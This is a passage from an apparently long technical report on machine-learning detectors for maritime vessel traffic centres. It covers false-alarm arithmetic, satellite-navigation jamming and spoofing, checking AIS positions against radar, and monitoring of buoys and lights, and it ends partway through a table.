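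Befort and colleagues also suggest that accurate advice from such a system could one day reduce the time at sea that operators need before they qualify. That would help with a shortage of staff but weaken a safeguard, because operators with less experience of ships have less knowledge to draw on when an alert looks wrong.

### Eight false alarms a day

This invented example shows why a detector that sounds accurate can be hard to use in practice. Suppose a centre handles 400 transits a day and 1 in 2,000 is dangerous, which is an average of one every five days. The detector flags 95 per cent of dangerous transits and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of harmless ones.

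True alarms per day: 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19

False alarms per day: 399.8 × 0.02 = 8.0

Precision: 0.19 / (0.19 + 8.0) = 2.3 per cent

The operators get about eight false alarms a day and a true one about every five days, or around 43 alarms for each real danger. This is mainly because dangerous transits are rare, rather than because of any fault in the detector. In a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless tracks, the same detector would have a precision of 98 per cent.

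Raising the threshold cuts the false alarms but misses more of the real dangers. The error rates in this table are invented too:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False alarms on harmless transits | False alarms per day | Dangerous transits missed per year, out of 73 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 20 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Medium | 95% | 2% | 8 | 4 | 2.3% |
| High | 80% | 0.5% | 2 | 15 | 7.4% |
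| Very high | 60% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 29 | 23% |

Even at the highest setting, more than three in four alarms are false, and the detector misses 29 dangerous transits a year. A detector with 95 per cent sensitivity would have to limit false alarms to about 1 in 2,100 harmless transits for half its alarms to be real.

Whether eight false alarms a day is too many depends on how much work it takes to check each one. Eight is tolerable if the operator can dismiss each with a glance at the chart, and may even help on a quiet night, but if each requires a radio call, the operator bothers eight ships a day for nothing. After 42 false alarms, an operator can also reasonably expect the next one to be false.

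### Error rates in recent research

Published results rarely include the figures a traffic centre would need for this calculation. Oliva, Tomei and Setola (2026), in *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps*, built a detector for the Baltic that compares each voyage with feasible routes through navigable water and also considers changes in speed and closeness to submarine cables. It achieved an AUC of 0.837 on test data, which means it rates a random abnormal voyage as more suspicious than a random normal one about 84 per cent of the time. That is much better than chance, but an AUC averages over all possible thresholds, so a centre can't use it to work out how many false alarms to expect at the threshold it chooses.

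Raw counts of flagged data give a better idea of the burden. *Federated Learning and Trajectory Compression for Enhanced AIS Coverage* (2025) describes a detector trained on a year of Danish AIS data and run on the traffic of 3 July 2018. It flagged only 3.5 per cent of AIS records (5,920 of 168,829), but those records came from 77 per cent of the ships (72 of 94). Because a ship sends many reports on each trip, even a low rate of flags per report can mean that the detector flags most ships at some point. The detector was intended to help decide which reports to keep when bandwidth is limited, where a generous threshold does little harm. On a VTS console, the same threshold would be unusable unless the software grouped the flags and ignored brief ones.

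Nobody knows how many of those flags were correct. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Movement Data* (2025) reports no known labelled benchmark for unusual movement in AIS data. It therefore compares two versions of its own model, one trained on pooled data and one trained without pooling. For July 2018, one version flagged about 153,000 anomalies and the other about 123,000. The comparison shows how far the two versions agree, but not which is right about the difference of about 30,000.

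*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of how much detection falls when the threshold is stricter, although it studies a different kind of AIS tool. It tests whether a receiver can recognise a ship by small peculiarities of its radio signal and so expose an impostor using that ship's identity. The tool detected 85.3 per cent of impostors at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent of genuine trials, 74.0 per cent at a rate of 2 per cent, and 63.7 per cent at 1 per cent. Detection at lower rates could not be measured reliably, because the 1 per cent result already depended on about five false alarms. The tool does not analyse movement, so these percentages do not apply to a detector like LEAS. Very low false-alarm rates are hard to measure for either kind of detector, however, and the arithmetic above suggests that a traffic centre needs rates far below 1 per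 cent.

### Too few accidents to learn from

The obvious remedy would be to train and test on real accidents, but there are too few. The Swedish researchers behind AUTOMON found 40 relevant groundings and collisions in four years, only four of them with a sufficiently detailed investigation report. Suppose a detector caught all of the accidents in a test. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the lowest true sensitivity consistent with that result is:

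0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of accidents

For four accidents, this gives 47 per cent. A detector that misses half of all accidents could catch four out of four by luck. For 40 accidents, the figure is 93 per cent, and a detector must catch 59 out of 59 to show a sensitivity of at least 95 per cent. The formula also assumes that the accidents are typical of future ones, which is doubtful when they come from several coasts and many types of ship.

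Researchers therefore make their own anomalies. *AIS-LLM* (2025) uses three types: a track shifted from its route, an abnormal heading and an abnormal speed. Oliva and colleagues similarly distorted normal tracks, sometimes in ways related to submarine cables, and produced a balanced data set of normal and abnormal voyages. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) defines its anomalies with equations so that other teams can test their detectors on the same cases. Its three types are unexpected AIS activity, route deviation and close approach. A language model helps score candidate anomalies, within limits that keep the ships' movements physically consistent.

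A shared benchmark is better than having each team evaluate its own work. But a test on artificial anomalies measures how well a detector finds the distortions that researchers thought of. A track shifted half a mile sideways by a program may be easier to spot than the track of a ship whose tired officer turns two minutes late. Precision in such a test also depends on how many anomalies the researchers put in, so a high figure is weak evidence of high precision at sea.

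Another problem can arise when the data is divided into training and test sets. Nielsen points out that if trips by the same ship appear in both, a model can learn that ship's movement patterns, which makes the results look better than they would for ships that were not in the training data.

### Unusual and dangerous

Even a perfect detector of unusual movement would raise many alarms about safe ships. A ship may turn to pick up a pilot, slow down because its berth is occupied, or circle while the crew makes repairs. It may also leave its usual track to give way to another ship, as the collision regulations require.

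The research covers more types of events than a VTS operator needs to act on. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) uses a list of five anomaly types: leaving a route, unexpected activity, arriving late in port, coming close to another vessel and entering a forbidden zone. Late arrival matters to a port planner but is seldom an emergency. Many detectors are also meant for security work, such as protecting cables or finding illegal activity. A VTS operator may have only minutes to assess a suspicious track that a coastguard analyst could study for an hour.

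The opposite error, missing a danger that looks normal, is worse. Two ships on ordinary routes can be about to collide, as in the Hjeltefjord, without doing anything a movement detector would flag, so a centre that installs one still needs a CPA alarm. The detector is better at detecting groundings that start when a ship fails to turn where others do, because going straight ahead is unusual there. The operator has to know which dangers each alarm covers.

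### When the traffic changes

A detector learns what is normal from the period its training data cover, so it may flag ordinary changes in traffic outside that period. Nielsen's data covered eight days in January, including only one weekend. Even in that short period, there were more fishing vessels on weekdays and more pleasure craft at the weekend. A detector trained on those data would have had almost no examples of summer sailing, and might flag many yachts in July.

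A new traffic lane causes a more dangerous kind of shift. Suppose an authority moves a lane two miles north to make room for a wind farm. Every ship that follows the new lane will pass through cells where few ships used to go, so the detector will raise repeated alarms. Operators will notice these immediately, but may miss that the detector still treats the old lane as normal. If a ship follows its outdated route towards the turbines, its track will match the training data and the learned detector will not raise an alarm.

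*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* shows how quickly a threshold can become outdated, though again for radio signals. A threshold set to give 5 per cent false alarms gave 20.9 per cent when reused at least ten days later. If the invented centre's false alarms rose in the same proportion, its operators would get about 33 a day instead of 8.

In that experiment, the remedy was simple because the tool still ranked genuine ships and impostors well, although all the scores had shifted. Resetting the threshold using the first quarter of the new traffic from known ships cut false alarms to 5.3 per cent, with 88.8 per cent detection. Using only the first tenth gave a stricter threshold, with 2.2 per cent false alarms but only 71.4 per cent detection. A new threshold won't correct a movement detector facing a new lane, because the detector ranks the wrong ships as suspicious.

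### Making the alarms bearable

Defenders of learned detectors can answer some of these objections well, most practically by ranking the alerts, as LEAS does with its four levels. Suppose the top level contains 90 per cent of the true alarms and 10 per cent of the false ones. In the invented centre, it would then produce 0.8 false alarms a day instead of 8, and its precision would be about 18 per cent instead of 2.3. The remaining alerts would stay on the screen without a sound. The gain depends on how good the ranking is, and a dangerous ship in the silent list is easy to overlook.

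Combining rules with learning is probably the strongest answer to false alerts, because rules can use facts missing from the ship's track, such as the chart, the type of ship or an agreement overheard on the radio. The LEAS developers say that combining situations this way reduces false alerts. That is plausible, and the maintenance vessel shows how it would work, but they have not published alert counts with and without the combination.

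Local retraining deals with differences between ports and with gradual change. LEAS derives its norms automatically from past AIS data, so a centre could in principle produce a set for its own waters and update it each season. But a newly opened lane has no past traffic to train on, so the centre would do better to rely on explicit rules there for the first weeks. Also, if ships have begun to cut a corner, the retrained detector will treat this as normal.

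A detector can also report its uncertainty. If only a dozen ships have ever passed through a cell, an "unusual course" there means very little. The alert could show that number next to the ship, so that the operator could treat it differently from an alert based on ten thousand passages. However, uncertainty figures calculated from old data don't reflect changes that are missing from the data. The abandoned lane has thousands of past passages behind it, so the software would report high confidence there even though the traffic pattern it learned is out of date.

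### VerifAI and the question of testing

Around the time LEAS began, several of its developers were also working out how an authority should check a learned system for use at sea. *VerifAI*, a 12-month study by Koch, Stach and colleagues presented in 2022, set out guidelines for the German Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency and for manufacturers. The study covers decision-making equipment on partly autonomous ships, not shore-based VTS tools, but much of its method would suit them.

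The study identifies three obstacles to certifying such systems: uncertainty about whether a system still works outside the conditions of its training, the difficulty of controlling data quality, and the novelty and complexity of the models. Its guideline for the agency sets out a preliminary audit, a main audit and a re-audit. The auditor breaks the system into modules and examines each module's inputs and outputs, so the same procedure can apply to different kinds of model. A second guideline explains to manufacturers how to design a system that an auditor can check. The study illustrates both guidelines with a fictitious product.

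The re-audit matters most when a traffic centre retrains its detector, because the original test did not cover the retrained version. The centre would need to run the old and new versions on the same recorded traffic and check which alarms have appeared or disappeared.

The study's worked example measures performance with a confusion matrix, a table that counts correct detections, misses, false alarms and cases where the detector correctly raised no alarm. These counts give sensitivity and precision, provided the test traffic resembles the port's own. If half the test tracks are dangerous but only about 1 in 2,000 is dangerous in the port, the centre has to recalculate precision for the port's rate. Hospitals have checked a learned alarm against patient outcomes in routine care. A traffic centre could start similarly by running a detector silently for a season and comparing its alarms with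 the incidents that operators logged.

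## Satellite-navigation interference: when reported ship positions are wrong

A movement detector such as LEAS compares the positions that ships report with past traffic, so it can be no more reliable than those reports. Many reports were wrong in 2025 and 2026 because radio interference with satellite navigation (GNSS) left ships in the Baltic, the Red Sea and the waters around the Strait of Hormuz with a false position or none, and AIS transmitted the fault to everyone ashore. Official warnings and counts document the interference reasonably well, but no traffic centre appears to have published how a learned tool performed during it. The likely effect on such tools therefore has to be inferred from how they use their inputs.

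### The scale of the interference

Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, publishes one of the few official series of ship reports of satellite-navigation interference. Its *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland* (2024, last updated May 2026) records hardly any reports before 2024, then 238 in 2024 and 231 in 2025. All came from the Gulf of Finland. Interference affected 119 vessels in the first four months of 2026, but the agency had switched from counting reports to counting vessels, so the figures can't show whether interference increased.

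A measuring station on the Danish island of Bornholm had recorded 30 cases of GPS interference in 2026 by the time Dagens PS published *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026), compared with 16 in all of 2025. The Swedish Maritime Administration's *Swedish navigational warnings in force* (2026) includes a warning dated 12 October about interference with GNSS, AIS and radar from the southern Baltic to the Gulf of Finland. However, in a survey described in Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf*, about a third of respondents encountered interference in the Baltic every day and another third never did.

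The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which warns merchant ships about threats in the Middle East, reported in May 2025 that satellite-navigation interference was higher than normal in both the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz (JMIC, 2025). It saw no link between the two. In October, it listed Port Sudan, Jeddah and Suez among the worst-affected places.

The largest numbers come from Hormuz after the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Lloyd's List Intelligence, a shipping-data company, logged 1,735 interference events on 655 vessels by 3 March, each typically lasting three to four hours. Windward, another data company, counted more than 1,100 affected ships on the first day, so the two firms were evidently counting different things. On 10 March, JMIC (2026) reported more than 600 events in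 24 hours.

By early May, JMIC was calling the interference sporadic and lower than in March. UA.News' *Captains urged to navigate without GPS amid Iran-linked jamming* (2026) reports that an expert told the UK parliament in evidence that an average of 970 vessels a day were jammed in June, which is hard to reconcile with JMIC's description. The evidence that interference around Hormuz affected hundreds of ships a day at the worst times is stronger than the evidence for any one total.

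### Four faults and what a learned tool does with them

In jamming, a transmitter blocks the weak satellite signals with noise, and the ship's receiver loses its position. In spoofing, a transmitter sends imitation satellite signals, and the receiver calculates a false position, often without the crew noticing. Someone can also falsify the AIS message while the ship's receiver works normally, or the crew can switch AIS off.

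| Fault | What reaches the traffic centre | Likely effect on a learned tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | AIS reports with an erratic position, an old one or none | Lost tracks |
| Spoofing | Well-formed reports of the wrong place, often from many ships at once | False alarms in bulk if positions jump; a confident wrong prediction if they move smoothly |
| Falsified AIS messages | A plausible track with a false position or identity, usually for one ship | A confident wrong prediction |
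| AIS switched off | No reports, though radar may still show an echo | No track at all, unless the tool also uses radar |

Jamming cuts off the recent positions that a learned predictor needs. When the reports stop, the tool can extend the old track for a while or drop the ship. An extended track soon becomes unreliable, since a ship at 12 knots covers 2 nautical miles in ten minutes. A dropped ship can't trigger an alarm, so an operator who sees no alarm can't tell whether a ship has been dropped or is behaving normally.

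By contrast, spoofing that makes reported positions jump causes many false alarms. If 30 ships in the area each set off an alarm every ten minutes for three hours, the centre receives 540 alarms, when it might otherwise expect eight false ones a day. A buoy that reports its own GNSS position can add to them by appearing to have dragged its anchor.

Smooth spoofing is worse because the tool raises no alarm. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports an analysis by the tracking company MarineTraffic in which ships off Ras Al Khaimah in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz on 10 March 2026. If such a false track followed a normal lane at a normal speed, a movement detector would give it a low anomaly score and a predictor would forecast the ship's arrival within a narrow range. The range would be narrow because past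 ships had used that lane so regularly, whether or not this ship was in it.

The reported headings revealed the false tracks because the headings did not match the ships' apparent movement. Heading usually comes from a compass that doesn't need satellites, so a simple rule can check for false positions by comparing heading with the reported course. Wind and current push ships sideways, so the rule has to tolerate some difference.

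Another check compares position errors across ships. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) searches AIS data for jumps in position that no ship could make, then keeps only the events in which several vessels show a related pattern. This should remove many single-ship equipment faults, but it will miss a slow drift, which contains no jump, and a single ship that falsifies its own messages.

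Falsified messages are a particular problem with the "shadow fleet", the poorly maintained tankers that carry Russian oil in evasion of sanctions. The Swedish Coast Guard's *Changes in the Baltic Sea* reports that more vessels are changing identity during a voyage and manipulating their AIS. When a ship has changed identity, a tool that uses ship type or past voyages would assess it using another ship's data, and the operator might call it by the wrong name.

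A ship with its AIS off is easier to understand than one reporting a wrong position. Sharma (2026) points out in *Dark Transits in Hormuz* that switching off AIS removes a ship's public identification but leaves it visible to radar and satellites. The centre then has a radar echo without a name, as Fedje did with the frigate in the Hjeltefjord.

### What centres saw and did

Most public descriptions of how interference looks on screen come from tracking companies, which receive the same AIS broadcasts as a traffic centre but generally lack its radar. At the end of February 2026, ships in the Gulf appeared at airports, on Iranian land and at a nuclear power plant. The errors could be more plausible in the central Baltic, where ships outside Russian territorial waters appeared to be inside them in spring 2025, according to Kusier (2025), in *Swedish maritime administration issues warning over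 GPS disruptions in the Baltic Sea*. An operator will find a tanker shown a few miles from its true position harder to spot than one shown at an airport, because it looks like ordinary traffic.

The best-documented operator responses come from Finland. In 2024 its coast guard said that jamming had caused ships to lose their way and that the authorities had to warn some away from islands and shallows, according to gCaptain's *Finland Warns of Russia's Satellite Jamming and Tanker Spoofing in Baltic Sea*. The following year the country's traffic centres, run by Fintraffic, intervened about 18,000 times and prevented eight possible groundings, according to Fintraffic's *Traffic's Vessel Traffic Services prevented eight merchant shipping vessels from potentially running* (2026). In each of the eight cases, a ship was heading for shallows and changed course after the centre called. Fintraffic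 does not attribute any of them to GNSS faults, so they are evidence that timely calls work but are only suggestive about interference. The centres also introduced a service that displays disturbances in satellite positioning.

Other authorities mostly issued warnings. On 10 June 2025 Traficom and other maritime authorities alerted mariners in the Gulf of Finland, and Finland and Estonia decided to report the disruptions to the IMO. The EU's maritime security centre for the Indian Ocean (MSCIO, 2026) advised ships near Hormuz to rely more on radar and landmarks. Qatar went furthest, suspending pleasure, tourist and fishing trips on 4 October 2025 over what its transport ministry called a technical fault in GPS, then easing the ban two days later, according to The Peninsula's *Transport Ministry announces full resumption of maritime navigation* (2025).

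### Two accidents and their causes

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah, on 10 May 2025. Three days later, the ship-tracking company Windward said that spoofing had probably caused the grounding (Schuler, 2025, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*). An executive at Pole Star Global, another ship-tracking company, then concluded that "GPS jamming" had given the crew false positions. The headline of Schuler's report on that conclusion, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (2025), presents the cause as settled. However, the executive was describing spoofing, which makes a receiver report false positions, whereas jamming tends to stop it from reporting any position.

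Neither company was conducting an official investigation. Their AIS evidence establishes that the ship was broadcasting wrong positions, one of them about 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). It can't show which position the officers were steering by or whether they checked it by radar. The officers would also have been unlikely to miss an error of 80 km. A displacement of a few hundred metres near the shoal would explain the grounding better, but the reported jumps are not evidence that one occurred.

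Reports disagree about where the *MSC Antonia* ran aground. Shipping Telegraph's *MSC Antonia still stranded after running aground off Jeddah* puts the ship about 20 nautical miles north-west of the port and says that the jamming claim could not be independently verified. Riviera's *MSC box ship grounds in apparent GPS jamming incident* (2025) quotes a consultant who puts it about 100 nautical miles south of the port.

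On 17 June 2025 the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided about 24 nautical miles off the UAE. The energy ministry's preliminary finding was that one of the vessels had made a navigational misjudgement, according to the state news agency, WAM (2025). The ministry did not link the collision to electronic interference, according to Baird Maritime's *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says*. Lloyd's List reported that *Front Eagle*'s owner, Frontline, called it a navigational incident unrelated to the regional conflict and promised a full investigation.

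The suspicion of interference came from tracking data. Many readers will take the title of Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* to mean that jamming caused the collision, though the wording means only that the jamming came first. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* describes an AIS replay in which *Front Eagle* turns sharply right. It also states that interference "unquestionably played a role", though it accepts that nobody has yet determined how large a one. The official statements do not support its certainty that interference played a role. A replay built from AIS reports in an area of interference is weak evidence of exactly how the ships moved. The officers could also have judged the other ship's range and bearing from radar without GNSS.

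The Finnish evidence of harm is less dramatic but more convincing. Traficom said in June 2025 that GNSS disruptions had already caused near misses in the Gulf of Finland, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Finland, Estonia warn ships over Gulf of Finland GNSS disruptions*.

### Checking AIS against radar

Because shore radar does not depend on the ship's receiver, the comparison that tracking software makes before merging radar and AIS can also expose a false position. Suppose the radar position is typically out by 40 m along each axis (east–west and north–south) and the AIS position by 30 m. If the errors are independent, they combine as squares:

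combined error = √(40² + 30²) = 50 m per axis

The software then measures the gap in units of that error. The result is the squared normalised distance:

d² = (east gap / combined error)² + (north gap / combined error)²

If AIS puts the ship 300 m east of its radar echo, d² is (300/50)², or 36. When both sensors work properly and their errors follow a bell curve, d² stays below 9.2 in 99 per cent of two-dimensional comparisons, which here means a gap of less than about 152 m. The probability that ordinary error alone produces a value of d² or more is e^(−d²/2). For a value of 36, this is about 1 in 66 million, so the software should report a disagreement.

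A 99 per cent limit still produces many false reports. A centre that compares 50 ships every ten seconds makes 432,000 comparisons a day, and 4,320 of them will exceed the limit even when nothing is wrong. Waiting for three failures in a row cuts that to about 0.4 a day, but only if successive errors are independent, and often they aren't. For example, a radar aerial misaligned by half a degree shifts every echo at a range of 5 nautical miles by about 80 m until somebody corrects it.

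### A slow drift

The test detects a sudden jump in a ship's reported position, but it can miss a slow drift if the software blends radar and AIS into one track and then compares each new report with that track.

With the errors above, the blend gives AIS 64 per cent of the weight and radar 36 per cent. Suppose spoofing moves the reported position by 1 m a second. After 200 seconds the AIS position is 200 m out, and the blended track has followed it for 128 m. The table gives d² for each comparison, keeping the combined error at 50 m for simplicity:

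| AIS error | AIS against radar | AIS against the blended track | Radar against the blended track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 16 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| 300 m | 36 | 4.7 | 14.7 |

At an offset of 200 m, a direct comparison of the radar and reported positions fails the test, but each passes when compared with the blended track, so the operator gets no warning. At 300 m, the radar echo fails its comparison with the blended track. If the software then rejects the echo, it discards the correct position and follows the false one from then on. The operator's best chance of noticing the error is if the software draws the rejected echo as a second symbol.

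The solution is to keep separate radar-only and AIS-only tracks and compare them before blending them. Averaging repeated comparisons helps detect smaller gaps between the tracks. If one comparison has an error of 50 m, a steady gap of 100 m scores (100/50)², or 4. Averaging nine independent comparisons reduces the error to 50/√9, or 16.7 m, and raises the score for the same gap to 36.

### *Royal Majesty*, 1995

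The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995 because nobody noticed that it had drifted off course. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose soon after departure from Bermuda. The receiver switched to dead reckoning from compass heading and speed, which does not correct for wind or current. It signalled the change with a brief chirp and the small letters "DR" on its display. About 34 hours later, the ship was some 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was, the error having grown at an average of only half a knot.

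The autopilot's alarm for bad positions compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, the two agreed and the alarm did not sound. A separate receiver that used the Loran-C shore transmitters was working, but the officers did not regularly compare its position with the GPS position. When one of them looked for a buoy on radar, he saw an echo about where he expected it and took it for that buoy, but it was probably a different one.

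The failure involved no interference, machine-learning tool or traffic centre, but it is still relevant here because comparing AIS with a track built largely from AIS has the same flaw as the autopilot's check.

### When radar can't settle it

Radar is the obvious way to check AIS positions, but a stray echo from rain or waves (clutter) can appear to confirm a false one, much as the wrong buoy did on *Royal Majesty*. Under the 99 per cent limit, any echo within 152 m counts as a match, which covers an area of about 0.07 square kilometres. With one stray echo per square kilometre, the chance that at least one falls inside that area is about 7 per cent, and with ten it is just over half.

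A headland, a building or a large ship can hide a vessel from the radar. The software should then indicate that it could not compare the vessel's reported position with radar. Treating a missing echo as a disagreement would raise a false alarm for every ship that passes behind the headland, while treating it as agreement would let a spoofed position pass unchecked.

Small craft cause the opposite problem, since many have no AIS. A rule that flagged every radar echo without an AIS report would flag many of the yachts in a harbour in summer. If a tanker's displaced AIS position lands close enough to a yacht, the software can also pair the two and label the yacht as the tanker.

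Interference can also affect radar. Traficom warns that a ship's radar picture may start to rotate if it takes its heading from a GNSS-based compass. *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) adds that GPS also synchronises clocks and steadies radar equipment on board. A shore radar doesn't need satellites to establish its own position, but the centre may still take its time from them. If the radar and AIS clocks differ by ten seconds, a ship moving at 15 knots will show a false gap of 77 m between its radar and AIS positions.

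Using AIS to label training data can introduce a subtler fault. Labelling radar echoes by hand is slow, so a developer may label an echo as a ship if an AIS report lies next to it. The model then learns that echoes without AIS are not ships, and it classifies small craft that don't transmit AIS as clutter. Under spoofing, the labels mark ships where there is only water. If the developer also tests the model against AIS, a model that copies a position 300 m out gets a perfect score, while one that correctly follows the radar is marked down for a 300 m error. The remedy is a test set with positions from another source, such as hand-checked radar and camera recordings.

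### Flags and independent sensors

The easiest remedy is to use information that AIS already carries. A position report includes a flag for whether the receiver is running its own integrity check, which compares signals from different satellites. It also includes a flag for accuracy and codes for a position that is estimated by dead reckoning, typed in by hand or unavailable. With the dead-reckoning code, an observer ashore would have known that *Royal Majesty*'s position was only an estimate, which the ship's officers missed. Developers lose all this information if they keep only position, course and speed when cleaning the data.

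The flags help most with jamming. A skilled spoofer sends false signals that agree with each other, so the integrity check passes. Traficom warns that navigation systems may fail to detect false information. Anyone who falsifies AIS messages can also set the flags to any value. The lack of a warning is therefore weak evidence that a position is correct, though a warning is still good reason to doubt it.

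Independent sensors are a stronger check, provided they really are independent. Two AIS receivers ashore will show the same false position. A camera doesn't depend on the ship's GNSS, and neither does a radio direction finder, which shows the bearing a ship's transmission came from. A GNSS monitor on the centre's roof may show nothing wrong while ships are experiencing interference. Sea and Job reports on a project that put an interference sensor on a research vessel in the southern Baltic, because a ship at sea meets signal conditions that can't be observed from shore.

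Radio calls can be quicker than any of these. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) recounts how seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, made radio calls during an episode of GPS interference late on 29 January 2026. An operator who hears several ships report the same problem learns something that an AIS-only detector can't, because the detector has no other source to compare with AIS.

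### Testing with inputs removed

An authority can find out how a tool behaves under interference before buying it. The tester takes recorded traffic, runs the tool on the complete data, then damages the data in a known way and runs it again:

| Change to the recording | What it imitates | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Delete AIS from a third of the ships for three hours | Jamming, or AIS switched off | Ships that vanish without notice |
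| Move 20 ships several miles at once | Spoofing with a jump | Number of alarms, and whether the tool groups them |
| Move one ship's AIS position by 1 m a second | Slow spoofing | Size of the error when the tool first flags it |
| Replace one ship's AIS track with a normal one from another day | Falsified messages | Whether the tool flags it at all |
| Delete radar from one sector | A blind sector or radar fault | Whether the tool shows that it has stopped cross-checking |

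Faults also need testing in pairs. For example, a tool that uses radar to catch a slow drift in a ship's reported position will miss the drift if a headland is blocking the radar.

Results with and without AIS should stay separate, because an average can hide the failure. Suppose a tool detects 95 per cent of dangerous situations with all its inputs and 60 per cent without AIS, and AIS is unusable a tenth of the time. Its average is 91.5 per cent, even though it misses 40 per cent of dangerous situations when ships are most likely to be unsure of their own positions.

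Developers can also delete inputs at random during training so that the model learns to work without them. This usually makes the model more reliable when data is missing, but it can also teach the model to produce a plausible track from very little data. The test should therefore check that the tool's stated uncertainty increases when an input disappears.

Artificial faults cover only what the tester thought of. Centres in the Gulf of Finland have experienced real interference for more than two years, and the coast guard there calls it practically constant in the eastern gulf, according to Dnes.bg's *Как руската електронна война принуждава корабите да се откажат от GPS?* (2026), which relays an investigation by The Times. Recordings from those centres, with the radar data kept alongside AIS, would make a better test than any faults a supplier could invent.

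### Telling the operator what is missing

A tool's display can look complete even when an input is missing. This happened before the bulk carrier *MESHKA* grounded off Landskrona, Sweden, on 31 May 2025, although GNSS played no part in the grounding. The ship's electronic chart system held only a coarse chart of the area, without the navigational marks, and gave no warning that a detailed chart was missing. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MESHKA* (2026) explains that the rules require such a system to warn when it has no chart at all, but not when it lacks a detailed one. An officer had checked the route using a list of dangers that stopped after 51 legs, and the ship grounded on leg 55.

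*MESHKA* passed a virtual buoy (a mark that exists only as an AIS signal) on the side that southbound ships hardly ever use. The traffic centre in Malmö had good charts but called too late, sixteen minutes afterwards, when the ship was already in shallow water. The centre later adjusted the alarm limits that determine when operators should call a ship that seems to be off course.

For a machine-learning tool ashore, predicting without radar or a trustworthy AIS position is the equivalent of the missing chart. This is a fallback mode, and operators need to know when they are in one, as the 2002 Überlingen air collision showed with much worse consequences. A general notice on the screen helps, but where interference is nearly constant, the notice will nearly always be on and people will stop reading it. Sweden's warning for most of the Baltic is also too general to show an operator which ships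 are displayed in the wrong place.

A note beside the ship, such as "AIS 300 m from radar since 03:12", is more useful because the operator can see which symbol to doubt and since when. The operator can then call the ship and ask for its radar range and bearing to a lighthouse, a check that takes about a minute and does not rely on satellites.

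## Buoys and lights: predicting failures from remote monitoring

Buoys are uncrewed, so the authority that maintains them depends on sensors, reports from passing ships and its own visits to learn that a light has failed or a buoy has moved. Machine learning might predict some of these failures early enough for a crew to deal with them on a planned trip. The evidence for this is thin, mainly a proposal for a Welsh port and one study of lighthouses with simulated faults. Official documents on monitoring and inspection are more solid and give a fair idea of what a predictor would have to improve on.

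### How an authority learns of a fault

Trinity House's *Monitoring services* describes the 24-hour monitoring centre of the lighthouse authority for England and Wales. The centre's telemetry (readings sent automatically from each aid) covers lamps, batteries and sound signals. A falling battery voltage can give staff some warning before a light goes out.

Some aids also broadcast by AIS. The standard message gives the aid's name, type and position, the status of its light, and whether it is off station, according to *Use of AIS as an Aid to Navigation (AtoN)* (2026), a notice from Irish Lights, the lighthouse authority for the island of Ireland. On a suitable chart display, the aid appears as a blue diamond, which turns red if the aid is off station.

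Ports still rely heavily on people to notice problems with buoys and lights. Milford Haven in Wales looks after 34 buoys and 8 beacons or lights along about 25 miles of waterway. A pilot or a ship that calls regularly is usually the first to tell the port that a buoy is missing, according to *Intelligent monitoring and maintenance of Aids to Navigation* (2021), a proposal by the British innovation agency Connected Places Catapult.

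Authorities also inspect aids, including the many run by harbours, councils and fish farms. In Northern Ireland, Irish Lights visits higher-risk local aids every year and the rest every second year. It inspected 400 of the 654 in the year to March 2025, according to its *Quality Assurance of the Local Aids to Navigation service for Northern Ireland*.

Drones can do part of this work. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Today we celebrate WAtoN Day 2023* (2023) describes a pilot project in Vejle Fjord in which inspectors used drones to check privately and municipally owned buoys. Inspections there cover a buoy's position, colour and shape. The authority was testing whether drones could streamline inspections, and it did not describe any software that analysed the images.

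| Source | What the authority learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Battery voltage, whether the lamp is on | A dirty lens; everything, if the radio link fails |
| AIS message from the aid | Position, status of the light | A dirty lens; a false GNSS position |
| Mariners' reports | What a crew can see from the ship | Faults that nobody passes or reports |
| Visit by ship | Condition of the whole aid, including the chain if the crew lifts the buoy | Faults that begin after the visit |
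| Drone | Position, colour, visible damage | The chain and anything else under water |

### What 99.8 per cent allows

IALA's availability targets depend on how much an aid matters to navigation. Authorities used to categorize aids by type, with big lighthouses in the top category and lit buoys in the bottom one, but a buoy at the entrance to a channel can now be in Category 1. The targets and the three-year period over which authorities calculate availability come from IALA's recommendation R0130, published in Spanish translation as *Categorización y objetivos de disponibilidad de las ayudas a la navegación* (2017).

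Rearranging the availability formula shows how rare failures must be:

mean time between failures = mean time to repair × availability / (1 − availability)

For a Category 1 aid with 48-hour repairs, this is 48 × 0.998/0.002, or 23,952 hours, which is about 2.7 years.

| Category | Importance to navigation | Target | Time out of service allowed in three years | Time between failures needed, with 48-hour repairs |
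|---|---|---|---|---|
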